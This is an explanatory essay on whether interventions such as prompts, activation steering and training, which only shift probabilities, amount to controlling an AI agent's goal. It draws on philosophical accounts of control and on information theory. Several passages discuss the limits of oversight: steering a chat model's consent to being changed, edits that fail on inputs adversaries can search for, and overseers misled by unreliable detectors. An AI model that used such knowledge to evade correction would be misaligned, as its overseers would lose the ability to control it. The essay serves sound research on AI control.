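# What counts as controlling an AI's goal when interventions only shift probabilities

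## What is an AI's goal, and how can it be intervened on?

An agent is an AI system that acts in an environment. It tends to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and people describe this tendency by saying that the agent has a goal. Researchers can shift the tendency by rewriting the agent's instructions, training it further, or editing the numbers inside it while it runs. These interventions usually only change probabilities, so the agent does what the researchers want more often than before but still sometimes does something else.

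In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. When they changed one of the 32,768 numbers that the network computes at one stage of its processing, it often headed for the part of the maze that matched the edited number, but in other cases it went elsewhere. Whether they controlled its goal depends partly on how we define control, but first on what the word "goal" refers to and why the edit failed where it did.

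### From numbers to actions

A neural network is a stack of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. Its weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one use to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for each input. Today's language models are transformers, whose layers pass along a running list of activations called the residual stream.

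Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a score to every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. A random draw from these probabilities, called sampling, picks one token, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text. Engineers turn such a model into an agent by having a program read the text and carry out the action it names, such as a click or a move.

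A policy gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*, written π(*a* | *s*). At a fork in a maze, a policy might give 0.8 to "left" and 0.2 to "right". Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities. The software divides each action's score by the temperature *T* before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of action *i* is proportional to exp(score*ᵢ* / *T*). If there are two actions, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring action.

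An outsider often has to estimate the policy by counting actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a language model through each of their grid mazes ten times at temperature 0.7 and used the relative frequency of each move as its probability. The model's probability for the final action token would have been misleading, because the model reasons in text before it acts. Chance enters while the model is writing that reasoning, and by the end of it the probability of one action is close to 1.

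### Two senses of "goal"

Philosophers have two main accounts of what it takes to want something, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies both to language models. Interpretationists hold that a system desires whatever goals its actions promote, and that its internal make-up doesn't directly matter. Representationalists require an internal state that represents the thing wanted and plays the right causal role in producing behaviour.

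Both accounts carry over to AI. In the behavioural sense, a goal is a pattern that explains a system's choices across varied circumstances. In the internal sense, a system has a goal representation, meaning activations that track what it is pursuing and that change its choices when someone alters them. Neither sense requires a mind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) is willing to attribute to a thermostat the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

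The words "across varied circumstances" matter because the same behaviour can come from a goal or a habit. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the classic test psychologists use to distinguish the two in rats. After a rat has learned to run to one spot in a maze for water, the experimenter moves the water. A rat acting from habit keeps running to the old spot. If the rat soon stops going there, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal, since a goal combines with new knowledge to produce new behaviour.

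Even varied behaviour can leave an AI's goal uncertain. Many combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same actions, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, and the problem is worse for language models than for animals, whose basic drives are easy to guess. Language models also change their behaviour when a user slightly rewords a request. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* offers two readings of this instability. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all of them. If the first reading is right, successfully editing a goal in one conversation is weak evidence that the edit will work in the next.

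Examining a system's internal representations is not enough by itself to identify its goals. Chalmers notes that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system can also represent an outcome because it believes the outcome has happened, without aiming at it. The definition of a goal representation therefore includes a causal test as well as a tracking test.

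A system can have a goal in either sense without having it in the other. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses a behavioural goal without a representation, using Daniel Dennett's example of a programmer who complains that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicts the program's play well, yet nothing in the program states that aim. In one version Cummins imagines, the program considers its weakest pieces first, moves on to stronger ones only when it finds no good move, and favours aggressive moves in its scoring. Few opening moves are aggressive, so it keeps reaching the queen too soon. In another version, the program tries to control the centre of the board with poor tactics, and good opponents exploit them to draw the queen out, so the "goal" depends partly on how opponents play. An engineer who searched either program for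 a queen-deployment goal to delete would find nothing, and would have to change the scoring rule or the tactics.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a similar point about neural networks. Two systems that both head for cheese may use quite different internal mechanisms to do so. A single system may also contain several mechanisms that produce the same result, so editing one can leave the others running.

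In the opposite case, a system contains information that doesn't govern its behaviour. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models navigating small grids in which they could see only the neighbouring cells. The researchers trained a linear readout, a weighted sum of activations, to rank the four possible moves by how close each would bring the agent to its destination. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the readout ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in under 2%. When they pushed the activations along the readout's direction, the model's choices changed little and inconsistently. Pushing along a different direction, derived from how activations shift when the moves' actual values differ, worked more reliably.

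The researchers trained the readout on correct answers, so its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model treats it as a ranking of moves. A direction that works well for reading something from the activations may also work poorly for intervening on it. In their fully visible mazes, for example, Arghal and colleagues could decode the destination's rough location from activations at a single layer, but replacing activations at a single layer, at the positions they tried, did not change the model's moves. Replacing activations had an effect only when done at all layers together, and only at certain tokens.

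### Four places to intervene

The easiest thing to change is the input text. A developer can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. This leaves the weights unchanged but changes the activations, and the effect depends on how the model has learned to respond to such text.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. Its effect ends when the edit stops, except for traces in text the model has already written. Training changes the weights, so its effect is present in every later run. Chalmers draws a similar distinction between attitudes that are active at a given moment, which correspond to activations, and standing attitudes, which correspond to weights.

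The last place to intervene is downstream of the model, where a developer can sample several outputs and let a person or a second program choose among them. This changes which output takes effect but not the policy. If each output is acceptable with probability 0.6, the outputs are independent and the chooser never errs, then the chance of getting an acceptable one from three samples is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. At temperature zero the three outputs would be identical, so choosing among them would not help.

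Developers can combine these methods. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) asked a chat model questions such as whether it would consent to being changed. Without intervention, the model gave consenting answers an average probability of 0.57. A system prompt encouraging such answers raised this to 0.79, steering alone raised it to 0.83, and the two together raised it to 0.93.

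### How a steering vector is computed

A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations. To find one, researchers write pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest and otherwise match. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions: both members of a pair contain the same question, one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers run both through the model, record the activations *h* at one layer, subtract, and average over all *N* pairs:

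*v* = (1/*N*) × Σ [*h*(positive example) − *h*(negative example)]

When the model is in use, they add the vector back at the same layer, multiplied by a coefficient α that sets the strength and, by its sign, the direction:

new *h* = *h* + α*v*

The later layers then process the altered activations as usual. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists one method that uses a single pair and adds the resulting vector at one token. The method of Panickssery and colleagues instead averages over many pairs, which reduces noise from the peculiarities of any one pair, and adds the resulting vector at every token after the prompt.

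Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the pairs contrast going left with going right:

| | Positive example (left) | Negative example (right) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Mean | | | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 1). Suppose that in the rest of this toy network, the score for "left" is the first activation and the score for "right" is zero. In a new maze the activations are (−1, 2), which gives "left" a probability of 27% at temperature 1. Adding the vector with α = 1 changes the activations to (1, 3) and raises the probability to 73%. In another maze the activations start at (−4, 1). The same vector moves them to (−2, 2), and the probability of "left" rises from 1.8% to 11.9%. The edit makes the agent more than six times as likely to go left,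 but it still goes right about 88% of the time.

The example is simpler than a real network because the vector always shifts the score by the same amount. In a transformer, the effect also depends on how later layers process the altered state, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. The method adds the same vector no matter how strongly the behaviour is already present, so the coefficient alone does not determine the result, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) stresses.

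The effect of α = 1 also depends on the layer and the model, because the typical size of the residual stream varies with both. Adding the vector (2, 1), which has a length of about 2.2, is a large change where activations typically have length 2 and a small one where they have length 50. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports the size of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation size at that layer.

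### Three sources of uncertainty

When someone reports that an edit works 70% of the time, the missing 30% can have different causes.

Random sampling is the most familiar source of variation in a model's actions. For the same input, the edited policy may give the wanted action a probability of 0.7, so repeated runs differ. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this variation, although in practice some remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending one prompt to a language model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The responses differed because computers round off sums, and the rounding depends on the order of addition, which varied with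 how many requests the server was handling together. Once the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

An edit that succeeds 70% of the time might have a 0.7 chance of success on every input, or it might always succeed on 70% of inputs and never on the rest. A test that runs each input once cannot distinguish these cases, but they call for different responses. If the chance is 0.7 on every input and someone can recognise a failure, one retry raises the success rate to 91%. If the edit always fails on particular inputs, retrying doesn't help. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove differences between inputs and can widen them. In the toy example, it turns the 73% maze into a certain success and the 12% maze into a certain failure. The output on each input is then fully determined, but the edit can still fail on a large share of inputs.

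Even if every run were repeatable, researchers might still know that a vector raised a score without knowing what it acted on. They then could not predict which new inputs it would work for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors meant to shift a model's judgment of whether an act was taboo, normal or expected, with the letters A, B and C standing for those answers. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. Under all five reassignments, the vectors pushed the model towards the old letters more than towards the intended meanings. In two of them, the vectors on average pushed the model away from the intended meaning, although they had looked clearly successful under the original lettering.

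Designers can guard against this confusion by randomising which letter marks the positive answer before computing the vector, as *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes. The problem also varies by dataset. On another dataset of moral judgments, Gao and colleagues found that the vectors followed meaning more than letters, though a gain in the score would look the same either way.

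Research on how steering works is at an early stage. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces how steering makes models refuse requests or comply with them. It finds that steering vectors act mostly through attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, by changing what information is moved, with little effect on which tokens it comes from. With the choice of tokens held constant, steering lost only about 9% of its performance across three families of models. These findings cover one behaviour, and it remains open whether vectors for other behaviours act in the same way.

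## When does changing a probability count as control?

An edit that works 70% of the time clearly has an effect, but whether it gives researchers control depends on what control is. Political scientists and philosophers developed rival accounts of control long before anyone edited a neural network. These accounts differ mainly over whether to measure control by how much an act raises the chance of an outcome, how often the outcome follows the act, or how well the connection between them holds when conditions change.

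### Control as a difference in probability

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defines power over people as getting them to do what they would not have done anyway. If a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right and they do, he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A police officer has power over drivers if he makes cars turn at a junction where most would have gone straight on.

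Dahl turned this idea into a formula. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the outcome if the person acts, and *p*₂ its probability if the person does not. The amount of power is the difference:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

His main example is a student, Jones, who has about a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Politely asking him to read it leaves the chance at 1%, so *M* is 0. If his professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99% and *M* is 0.98. *M* reaches its maximum of 1 when the outcome is certain with the act and impossible without it. *M* can also be negative. For example, if a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, the boy may go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed home.

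Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, though he accepted that other purposes call for distinctions. Anyone who uses the words this way must count every positive *M* as some degree of control. The measure also ignores intentions. An edit that accidentally makes a model dishonest can score as high as one that makes it honest as intended, whereas control in the ordinary sense requires the controller to have an aim.

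A difference in probability can also arise without any causal connection, a problem Dahl deliberately left aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the stock example of a barometer. Its reading is correlated with storms because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm. Working out *p*₁ and *p*₂ from cases in which someone intervenes, rather than cases in which the act merely happens to occur, avoids this problem. Such interventions are hard to carry out on senators, but a researcher can easily run the same input through a neural network with and without an edit.

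Two amounts of power can be impossible to compare, even with good estimates. Dahl could almost certainly get each of ten students to attend a Friday exam, while the New Haven police could stop about half the people who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He saw no valid way to say who had more power. That would require a single scale combining the kind of behaviour that changes, the number of people who change it and the size of the change in probability.

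Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, pointed out that a negative *M* is as useful as a positive one to anybody who knows about it. The father can keep his son at home by telling him to go swimming, but only if he knows in advance that his son will do the opposite. Suppose a steering vector raises the probability of a behaviour by 0.4 on half of all inputs and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half. Its average *M* is zero even though it strongly affects the behaviour on every input, and nobody can exploit the reversals without first finding out which inputs they occur on.

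Riker also noticed that *M* compares only one pair of actors at a time. In a committee of three equal voters who cannot sway one another, every *M* is zero, even though their votes decide the outcome. A score of zero can therefore come from measuring too small a part of the system, as when Arghal and colleagues replaced activations at only one layer of their maze-running model.

Riker traced these problems to an everyday notion of cause that works like a recipe, in which doing one thing makes another follow. A recipe takes everything else as fixed. "Restrict supply and the price will rise" is good advice to a monopolist while demand holds steady, but the price may not rise if demand falls at the same time. Similarly, an *M* measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

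### Control as a success rate

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control* (2014), defines control partly by whether an agent would still succeed if conditions changed. He describes Frankie, a hopeless batter who has never hit a home run. Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits one. He intended to hit a home run and his swing caused it, but he did not control the outcome. If the ball had come in one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or if his muscles had been slightly more tired, he would almost certainly have missed.

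Shepherd measures people's control over something they intend by how often they succeed across a large and well-selected set of counterfactual circumstances, meaning situations that could have arisen, in which they try to do it. The rate also depends on what counts as success. In his example, a dart player throws at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances, hitting it 11 times and landing within five inches of it 82 times. His control over hitting the bullseye is 0.11, and his control over getting within five inches is 0.82. Similarly, an edit that seldom sends an agent to one exact square of a maze but often sends it to the right area gives little control over reaching the square and more control over reaching the area.

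Shepherd was writing about people's control over their own behaviour. His account can be applied to AI by treating the researcher as the player and the model's action as the place where the dart lands. Two of his distinctions are useful here. Control is narrow when the test holds the surroundings fixed and wide when they vary. An amateur may throw well with his own darts in his own pub and badly everywhere else. Control is also "hot" when there is some contrary motivation and "cold" when there is none. A basketball player called Nic makes 91% of his free throws (unopposed shots from a fixed line), but misses when he is nervous and the game depends on him. For a language model, the closest equivalent of a hot test is a prompt that works against the edit.

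An edit that works 70% of the time gives wide control of 0.7, whatever causes its failures. Narrow control is 0.7 on every input if the failures are random, but 1 on some inputs and 0 on others if the edit always fails on the same inputs.

The account's weak point is the phrase "well-selected". Shepherd calls a set of circumstances well-selected, roughly, if it gives an interesting measure of control. He adds that the set must be large and must fix the person's abilities in some principled way, but these conditions still leave a lot of choice. A developer who wanted to report a high degree of control could choose the circumstances in which an edit works.

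### Control as a dependable cause

Interventionism is the theory that causes are things one could change in order to change something else. The philosopher Lauren Ross applies it to disease in *Causal Control*. By her minimal standard, a factor has causal control over a disease if, in some circumstances, changing that factor alone would change whether the disease occurs, or just how probable it is. Lack of sleep meets this standard for flu because it weakens the immune system.

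Ross explains why doctors still say that a virus causes flu. Targeting the virus, for instance by vaccination, gives what she calls specific control (it covers most or all cases of that flu), probable control (it makes prevention likely in each case) and stable control (it works across many kinds of people and environments). To illustrate probable control, she compares two light switches. Turning the first switch up gives a 99% chance that the light is on, and turning it down gives a 99% chance that it is off. For the second switch, both figures are 60%. In Dahl's terms, the first switch has an *M* of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 over the light being on, and the second has an *M* of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

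*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) is about the stability of causal relations. In one story, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and it shatters. In another, Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She does, and his rock shatters it. In both stories the bottle breaks if Suzy acts and stays whole if she does not. But her throw would also have broken the bottle a moment later or ten feet to the right, while her scratch would have done nothing if Billy had been away or had made no promise. Woodward argues that people find claims like "Suzy's scratch caused the bottle to shatter" defective, or at least importantly different from ordinary causal claims.

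He also finds that, in these judgments, people care much more about whether "if she acts, the bottle breaks" would hold under other conditions than about whether "if she doesn't act, the bottle stays whole" would. In terms of probabilities, a stable *p*₁ matters more than a stable *p*₂. This fits the needs of someone who has to rely on an AI system, because good behaviour everywhere after an edit is worth having even if behaviour before the edit varied widely.

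Woodward also grades causes by specificity and proportionality, which Lüchinger (2022) explains with simple examples in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*. Specificity is how precisely the settings of the cause fix the state of the effect. A switch that fully determines whether a bulb is on is maximally specific, while a switch that leaves the bulb on or off with probability 0.5 at every setting has no specificity. Proportionality is whether the cause is described at the right level of detail. If a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet cloth, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since any red cloth would have had the same effect. By the same standard, "the vector makes the model choose the letter A" is a better description of some of Gao and colleagues' steering vectors than "the vector makes the model judge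 the act taboo".

A more specific cause does not always move probabilities further. Lüchinger measured both specificity, expressed as information, and the size of the probability shift for 729 probability distributions. The two measures were loosely associated, but in some comparisons one rose while the other fell. How far an intervention moves a probability is therefore worth measuring separately from its specificity.

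Interventions also differ in how completely they determine the variable they act on. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes "soft" interventions, which add to a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. For example, if experimenters give people random amounts of extra income, those people still receive their wages. Steering is soft in this sense because the vector only shifts the activations, which still depend on the input, whereas replacing the activations removes that dependence.

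### Five hard cases

The accounts lead to different conclusions about the same cases. For the third row below, suppose there are ten equally common settings. An edit always produces the wanted outcome in one of them, and the outcome never happens in the other nine or without the edit.

| Case | Dahl's *M* | Shepherd's success rate | Woodward's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability rises from 1% to 40% | 0.39 | 0.40 | A cause |
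| Probability rises from 98% to 99.9% | 0.019 | 0.999 | A cause |
| Certain success in one setting of ten | 1 in that setting, 0 elsewhere | 1 in that setting, 0.1 overall | A cause, but unstable |
| The outcome would have happened anyway | 0 | Depends on the definition | Not a cause |
| A lucky success | Near 0 | Near 0 | A cause on that occasion, but unstable |

By Dahl's measure, the rise to 40% is about twenty times as large as the rise to 99.9%. Shepherd's measure reverses the order. The rise to 40% shows more influence, but an agent that does the right thing 40% of the time still fails in 600 of every 1,000 runs. The rise to 99.9% cuts failures from 20 in every 1,000 runs to 1, which is by far the better position for someone who depends on the agent.

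However, most of the 99.9% is due to whatever made the agent behave well 98% of the time before the edit. If later training lowered that baseline to 50%, the edit might again add only 1.9 percentage points, or it might add much more. In a toy network where a vector always adds the same amount to a score, a vector that raises the probability from 98% to 99.9% would raise it from 50% to about 95%. Researchers would have to retest the edit at the new baseline to find out how much it adds.

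An intervention that always works in one setting gives control in that setting. That may be enough if the system never operates elsewhere. Ross makes a similar point about medicine, where the circumstances that matter are the ones in which people actually live and want to prevent disease. She imagines that dietary vitamin C prevents scurvy only in people who have a gene for brown hair and live in Florida. A doctor in Florida could make some use of that, but vitamin C would be a poor treatment for scurvy in general. AI developers face an extra difficulty, because they often cannot list in advance the settings in which people will use a model.

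Shepherd's account is unsettled on whether a person controls an outcome that would have happened anyway. His definition for intentions counts only successes that the person's own causal powers help to produce, which excludes the man commanding traffic from the street corner. His simpler definition for goals counts how often people achieve what they are trying to achieve. Read literally, it gives that man almost perfect control over the drivers. A success rate therefore needs to be compared with how often the outcome would happen without the attempt.

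A score of zero can also be misleading, since an overseer may have control without stepping in. Suppose an overseer watches an agent, ready to step in if it goes wrong, and today the agent goes right by itself. *M* is zero for stepping in today but positive for standing by, because over many days, including some on which the agent would have gone wrong, the overseer's presence makes the right outcome more likely.

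Luck can make a useless edit appear to work, mainly when there are few tests. A researcher who tries an edit once and sees it work can't tell whether the edit or luck produced the result. If twenty useless edits are each tested once, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

### Does control require certainty?

Some people will feel that none of this is control, since the unwanted outcome can still happen. Their argument might run as follows:

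1. To control whether something happens is to settle whether it happens.
2. An act settles whether something happens only if, once someone has acted, the thing cannot fail to happen.
3. When an intervention merely raises a probability to some value below 1, the outcome can still fail to happen.
4. So an intervention that merely raises a probability is never control.

The argument draws on a strict notion of causation that Riker wanted political scientists to use in defining power. Under this notion, A causes B only if B occurs when A has occurred and not otherwise, which leaves nothing to chance. Woodward notes that some people may describe unstable causes as genuine but lacking some feature related to control or necessitation. More directly, if an edited model takes the wanted action with probability 0.7, a random draw determines what it does on any particular run, and the researcher does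 not choose the draw.

Step 2 looks too strong, though. Shepherd describes a basketball player, Dwight, who makes half his free throws. Suppose he shoots twice in the same way, and one shot goes in while tiny random disturbances make the other miss. Shepherd holds that Dwight exercised the same degree of control both times. Step 2 implies that he exercised none, and that even a player who makes 91% of his free throws has no control over whether they go in. It would also be odd to deny that Ross's better switch controls the light, as step 2 requires, because it leaves the light in the wrong state 1% of the time.

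Someone who thinks control requires certainty could require it only under normal conditions. They would then have to specify which conditions are normal, and the requirement would be a success rate of 1 across those conditions. That is the highest degree of control on Shepherd's scale, and requiring it gives no reason to deny that 0.99 is also a high degree.

Still, the comparison with human skill is limited. A player who misses can see the miss and try again with roughly the same chance as before. An edit that fails on one kind of input may fail on it every time without anyone noticing, and people who want the model to misbehave can search for such inputs. So control can be imperfect without being good enough to rely on. Ross's worse switch, at 60%, influences the light, but few people would say it controls the light. None of these accounts defines the point at which influence becomes control.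 How low the failure rate must be depends on how much harm a failure would do.

### Five questions about an intervention

Dahl's trouble in comparing his students with the parked cars suggests that asking five separate questions is more informative than combining all of this into one score.

1. **How far does the probability move?** This is Dahl's *M*, and answering it requires a baseline. If an agent behaves well 98% of the time after an edit and did so 98% of the time before, the edit has achieved nothing on average.

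2. **How high does the probability end?** A large rise can still leave frequent failures, as the rise from 1% to 40% does. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know how often the unwanted behaviour remains.

3. **Over what circumstances does the effect hold?** An average can hide inputs on which an edit does nothing or backfires. Researchers should state the range before they measure, so that they cannot choose it to suit the result, and it should include circumstances that work against the edit.

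4. **How specifically does the intervention act?** This means whether it changes its target and leaves other things alone, which is different from Woodward's sense of how precisely a cause fixes its effect. As Ross observes, there is in a sense no disease in a dead patient, but nobody wants control of that kind. An edit that stops a model from giving dangerous advice by making all its answers incoherent has the same defect.

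5. **For how long does the effect last?** Shepherd describes a man called Jim who intends to lose 15 pounds in a month and loses only 7, partly because he keeps wanting strong beer after dinner and often gives in. An agent on a long task may likewise meet the same pull away from the intended goal many times. If an edit holds at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it holds through all 100 steps of a task only about 37% of the time.

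## How can partial control be measured?

Dahl's *M* compares the effects of two actions on one outcome. But a developer may be able to choose among a dozen strengths of a steering vector, and the model may respond in hundreds of ways. Information theory has a measure that covers such cases. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, is instead used to determine which outcomes a controller can bring about at all, and from which starting points.

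### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If each outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To use it as a measure of control, take the controller's setting *C* and the outcome *X*′:

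*I*(*X*′; *C*) = *H*(*X*′) − *H*(*X*′ | *C*)

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the setting.

Suppose an edit has two settings, one meant to send an agent left and the other right, and a researcher uses them equally often. The agent goes left with probability 0.9 under the "left" setting and 0.1 under the "right" setting. Across both settings it goes left half the time, so *H*(*X*′) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the setting still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the edit gives 0.53 bits of control. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the remaining uncertainty is 0.97 bits and the edit gives 0.03 bits of control.

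The same calculation works for the cases discussed earlier, again with both settings equally common:

| Probability of the target under each setting | Dahl's *M* | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 (Ross's better switch) | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (Ross's worse switch) | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 and 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 and 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.008 |

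Ross's better switch has about five times the *M* of the worse one but about thirty times the information. Information is roughly proportional to the square of *M* when the odds are near even, so weak edits look much weaker in bits than in percentage points.

The last row shows that mutual information has one of the same limitations as *M*. The rise from 98% to 99.9% yields less than a hundredth of a bit, because there was little uncertainty to remove.

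Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the agent does what the controller wanted. An agent that always goes right under the "left" setting and left under the "right" setting scores a full bit. Such an agent is useful to anyone who knows about the reversal, as Riker said of negative power.

### A controller as a noisy channel

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* treats a controller as a communication channel, like a telephone line with static. A system starts in state *x*, the controller takes setting *c*, and the system ends in state *x*′ with probability *p*(*x*′ | *x*, *c*). For a steered language model, *x* could be the prompt, *c* the steering vector and its strength, and *x*′ the response.

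They call a system perfectly controllable from *x* if, for every possible final state, some setting produces it with probability 1. When chance also affects the final state, the control loss, *H*(*X*′ | *x*, *C*), is the uncertainty about that state that remains once the starting state and the setting are known. In the left-right example, the loss is 0.47 bits.

The control loss comes from noise. One can rewrite any random process as a deterministic one with a hidden random input, *Z*. In a language model, *Z* would be the random draws that pick each token. Touchette and Lloyd prove that, when the controller chooses the best settings, the average control loss is at most the entropy of *Z*. In the left-right example, the noise reverses the agent's move 10% of the time, so its entropy is 0.47 bits, and the control loss equals that full amount.

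At temperature zero, a language model has almost no such noise, so the loss is close to zero. A developer may still lack control, either because no available setting produces the response they want or because they don't know which setting does so for a given prompt.

The measured amount of control can depend on whether researchers calculate mutual information separately for each starting state. If a vector raises a behaviour's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 on half of all inputs and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 on the other half, the behaviour is equally likely on average with and without the vector, so the mutual information is zero. When researchers calculate it separately for each input, it is about 0.15 bits on every input.

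*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a measure of this kind to robot policies that take instructions in ordinary language. It estimates *I*(*A*; *L* | *S*), the information that the instruction *L* gives about the robot's action *A* once the physical state *S* is fixed. All three policies tested completed more than 90% of tasks when they had one instruction from start to finish. When the researchers changed the instruction partway through, the average success rates on the new task were 25%, 30% and 40%. For instance, a robot already moving towards the oven might close it even after someone had told it to put the bowl in the sink.

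Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Each demonstration followed a single instruction, so the arm's position usually predicted the next movement and the instruction added little information. A high success rate on single tasks is therefore weak evidence that the instruction controls the robot. For example, once the arm is moving toward the oven, a robot told to "close the oven" succeeds because it would have closed the oven anyway.

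### What a controller gains by looking first

A controller is open-loop if it acts without checking the system's state and closed-loop if it checks first. A steering vector of fixed strength is open-loop, because it adds the same numbers whatever the activations are. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes closed-loop alternatives, including one that adjusts activations at every step of generation.

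How much can checking help? Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound:

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*)

Here Δ*H* is the reduction in uncertainty about the system between start and finish. The open-loop term is the largest reduction possible without observing the system. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the information the controller has gathered about the starting state. It differs from *I*(*X*′; *C*), the information that the controller's setting gives about the outcome. Each bit gathered can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond the open-loop maximum.

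In their example, a system starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a controller can only leave it alone or flip it. Flipping it without knowing its state leaves 0 and 1 equally likely. A controller that first reads the state gains one bit of information. It can then flip every 1 and leave every 0, which removes one bit of uncertainty because the system always ends at 0.

If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the system ends at 0 with probability 0.9, and the controller removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, exactly as much information as the sensor supplies.

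Acting on a poor sensor can also make things worse. If the system was already at 0 in 95% of cases, a controller that acts on the same sensor leaves it at 0 in only 90%. Likewise, an overseer who corrects a usually well-behaved agent because of an unreliable detector may make its behavior worse.

The bound concerns uncertainty, which can vanish even when the system settles in the wrong state. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control.

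### Bits depend on how often each setting is used

The figure of 0.53 bits applies when the researcher uses both settings equally often. If the researcher chooses "left" 99% of the time, the same edit gives about 0.025 bits, because anyone could predict the agent's move fairly well without knowing the setting. By this measure, an edit that a developer never switches off gives zero bits, however well it works.

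In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths and colleagues use information theory to measure specificity in Woodward's sense, which means how precisely a cause fixes its effect. They show that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) illustrates this with a light switch, whose power over the bulb would vary with how often the person in the house happened to flip it.

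Researchers can treat all settings of an edit as equally likely when they want to measure what the edit could do. The frequencies from actual use are better suited to measuring how much of the variation in an agent's behaviour the edit accounts for. Two figures in bits are comparable only if the researchers weighted the settings in the same way.

The probabilities used to measure partial control must come from interventions. In *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023) imagine an ice-cream shop where the number of people wearing shorts gives 0.56 bits of information about sales and advertising gives 0.41. Yet handing out shorts would not increase sales, because warm weather causes both the shorts and the sales. They therefore calculate information from settings that an experimenter assigns independently of everything else.

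### Which outcomes can a controller reach?

A developer may care less about bits than about whether a model can produce a certain kind of output at all. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit released by Apple, adapts three ideas from control theory to answer this question for models that generate text or images.

The **reachable set** contains every outcome that some input can produce from a given starting state within a given number of turns. In most of their language-model experiments, the starting state is the opening of a conversation, the inputs are a user's later requests, and the outcome is a measured property of the model's reply, such as its length.

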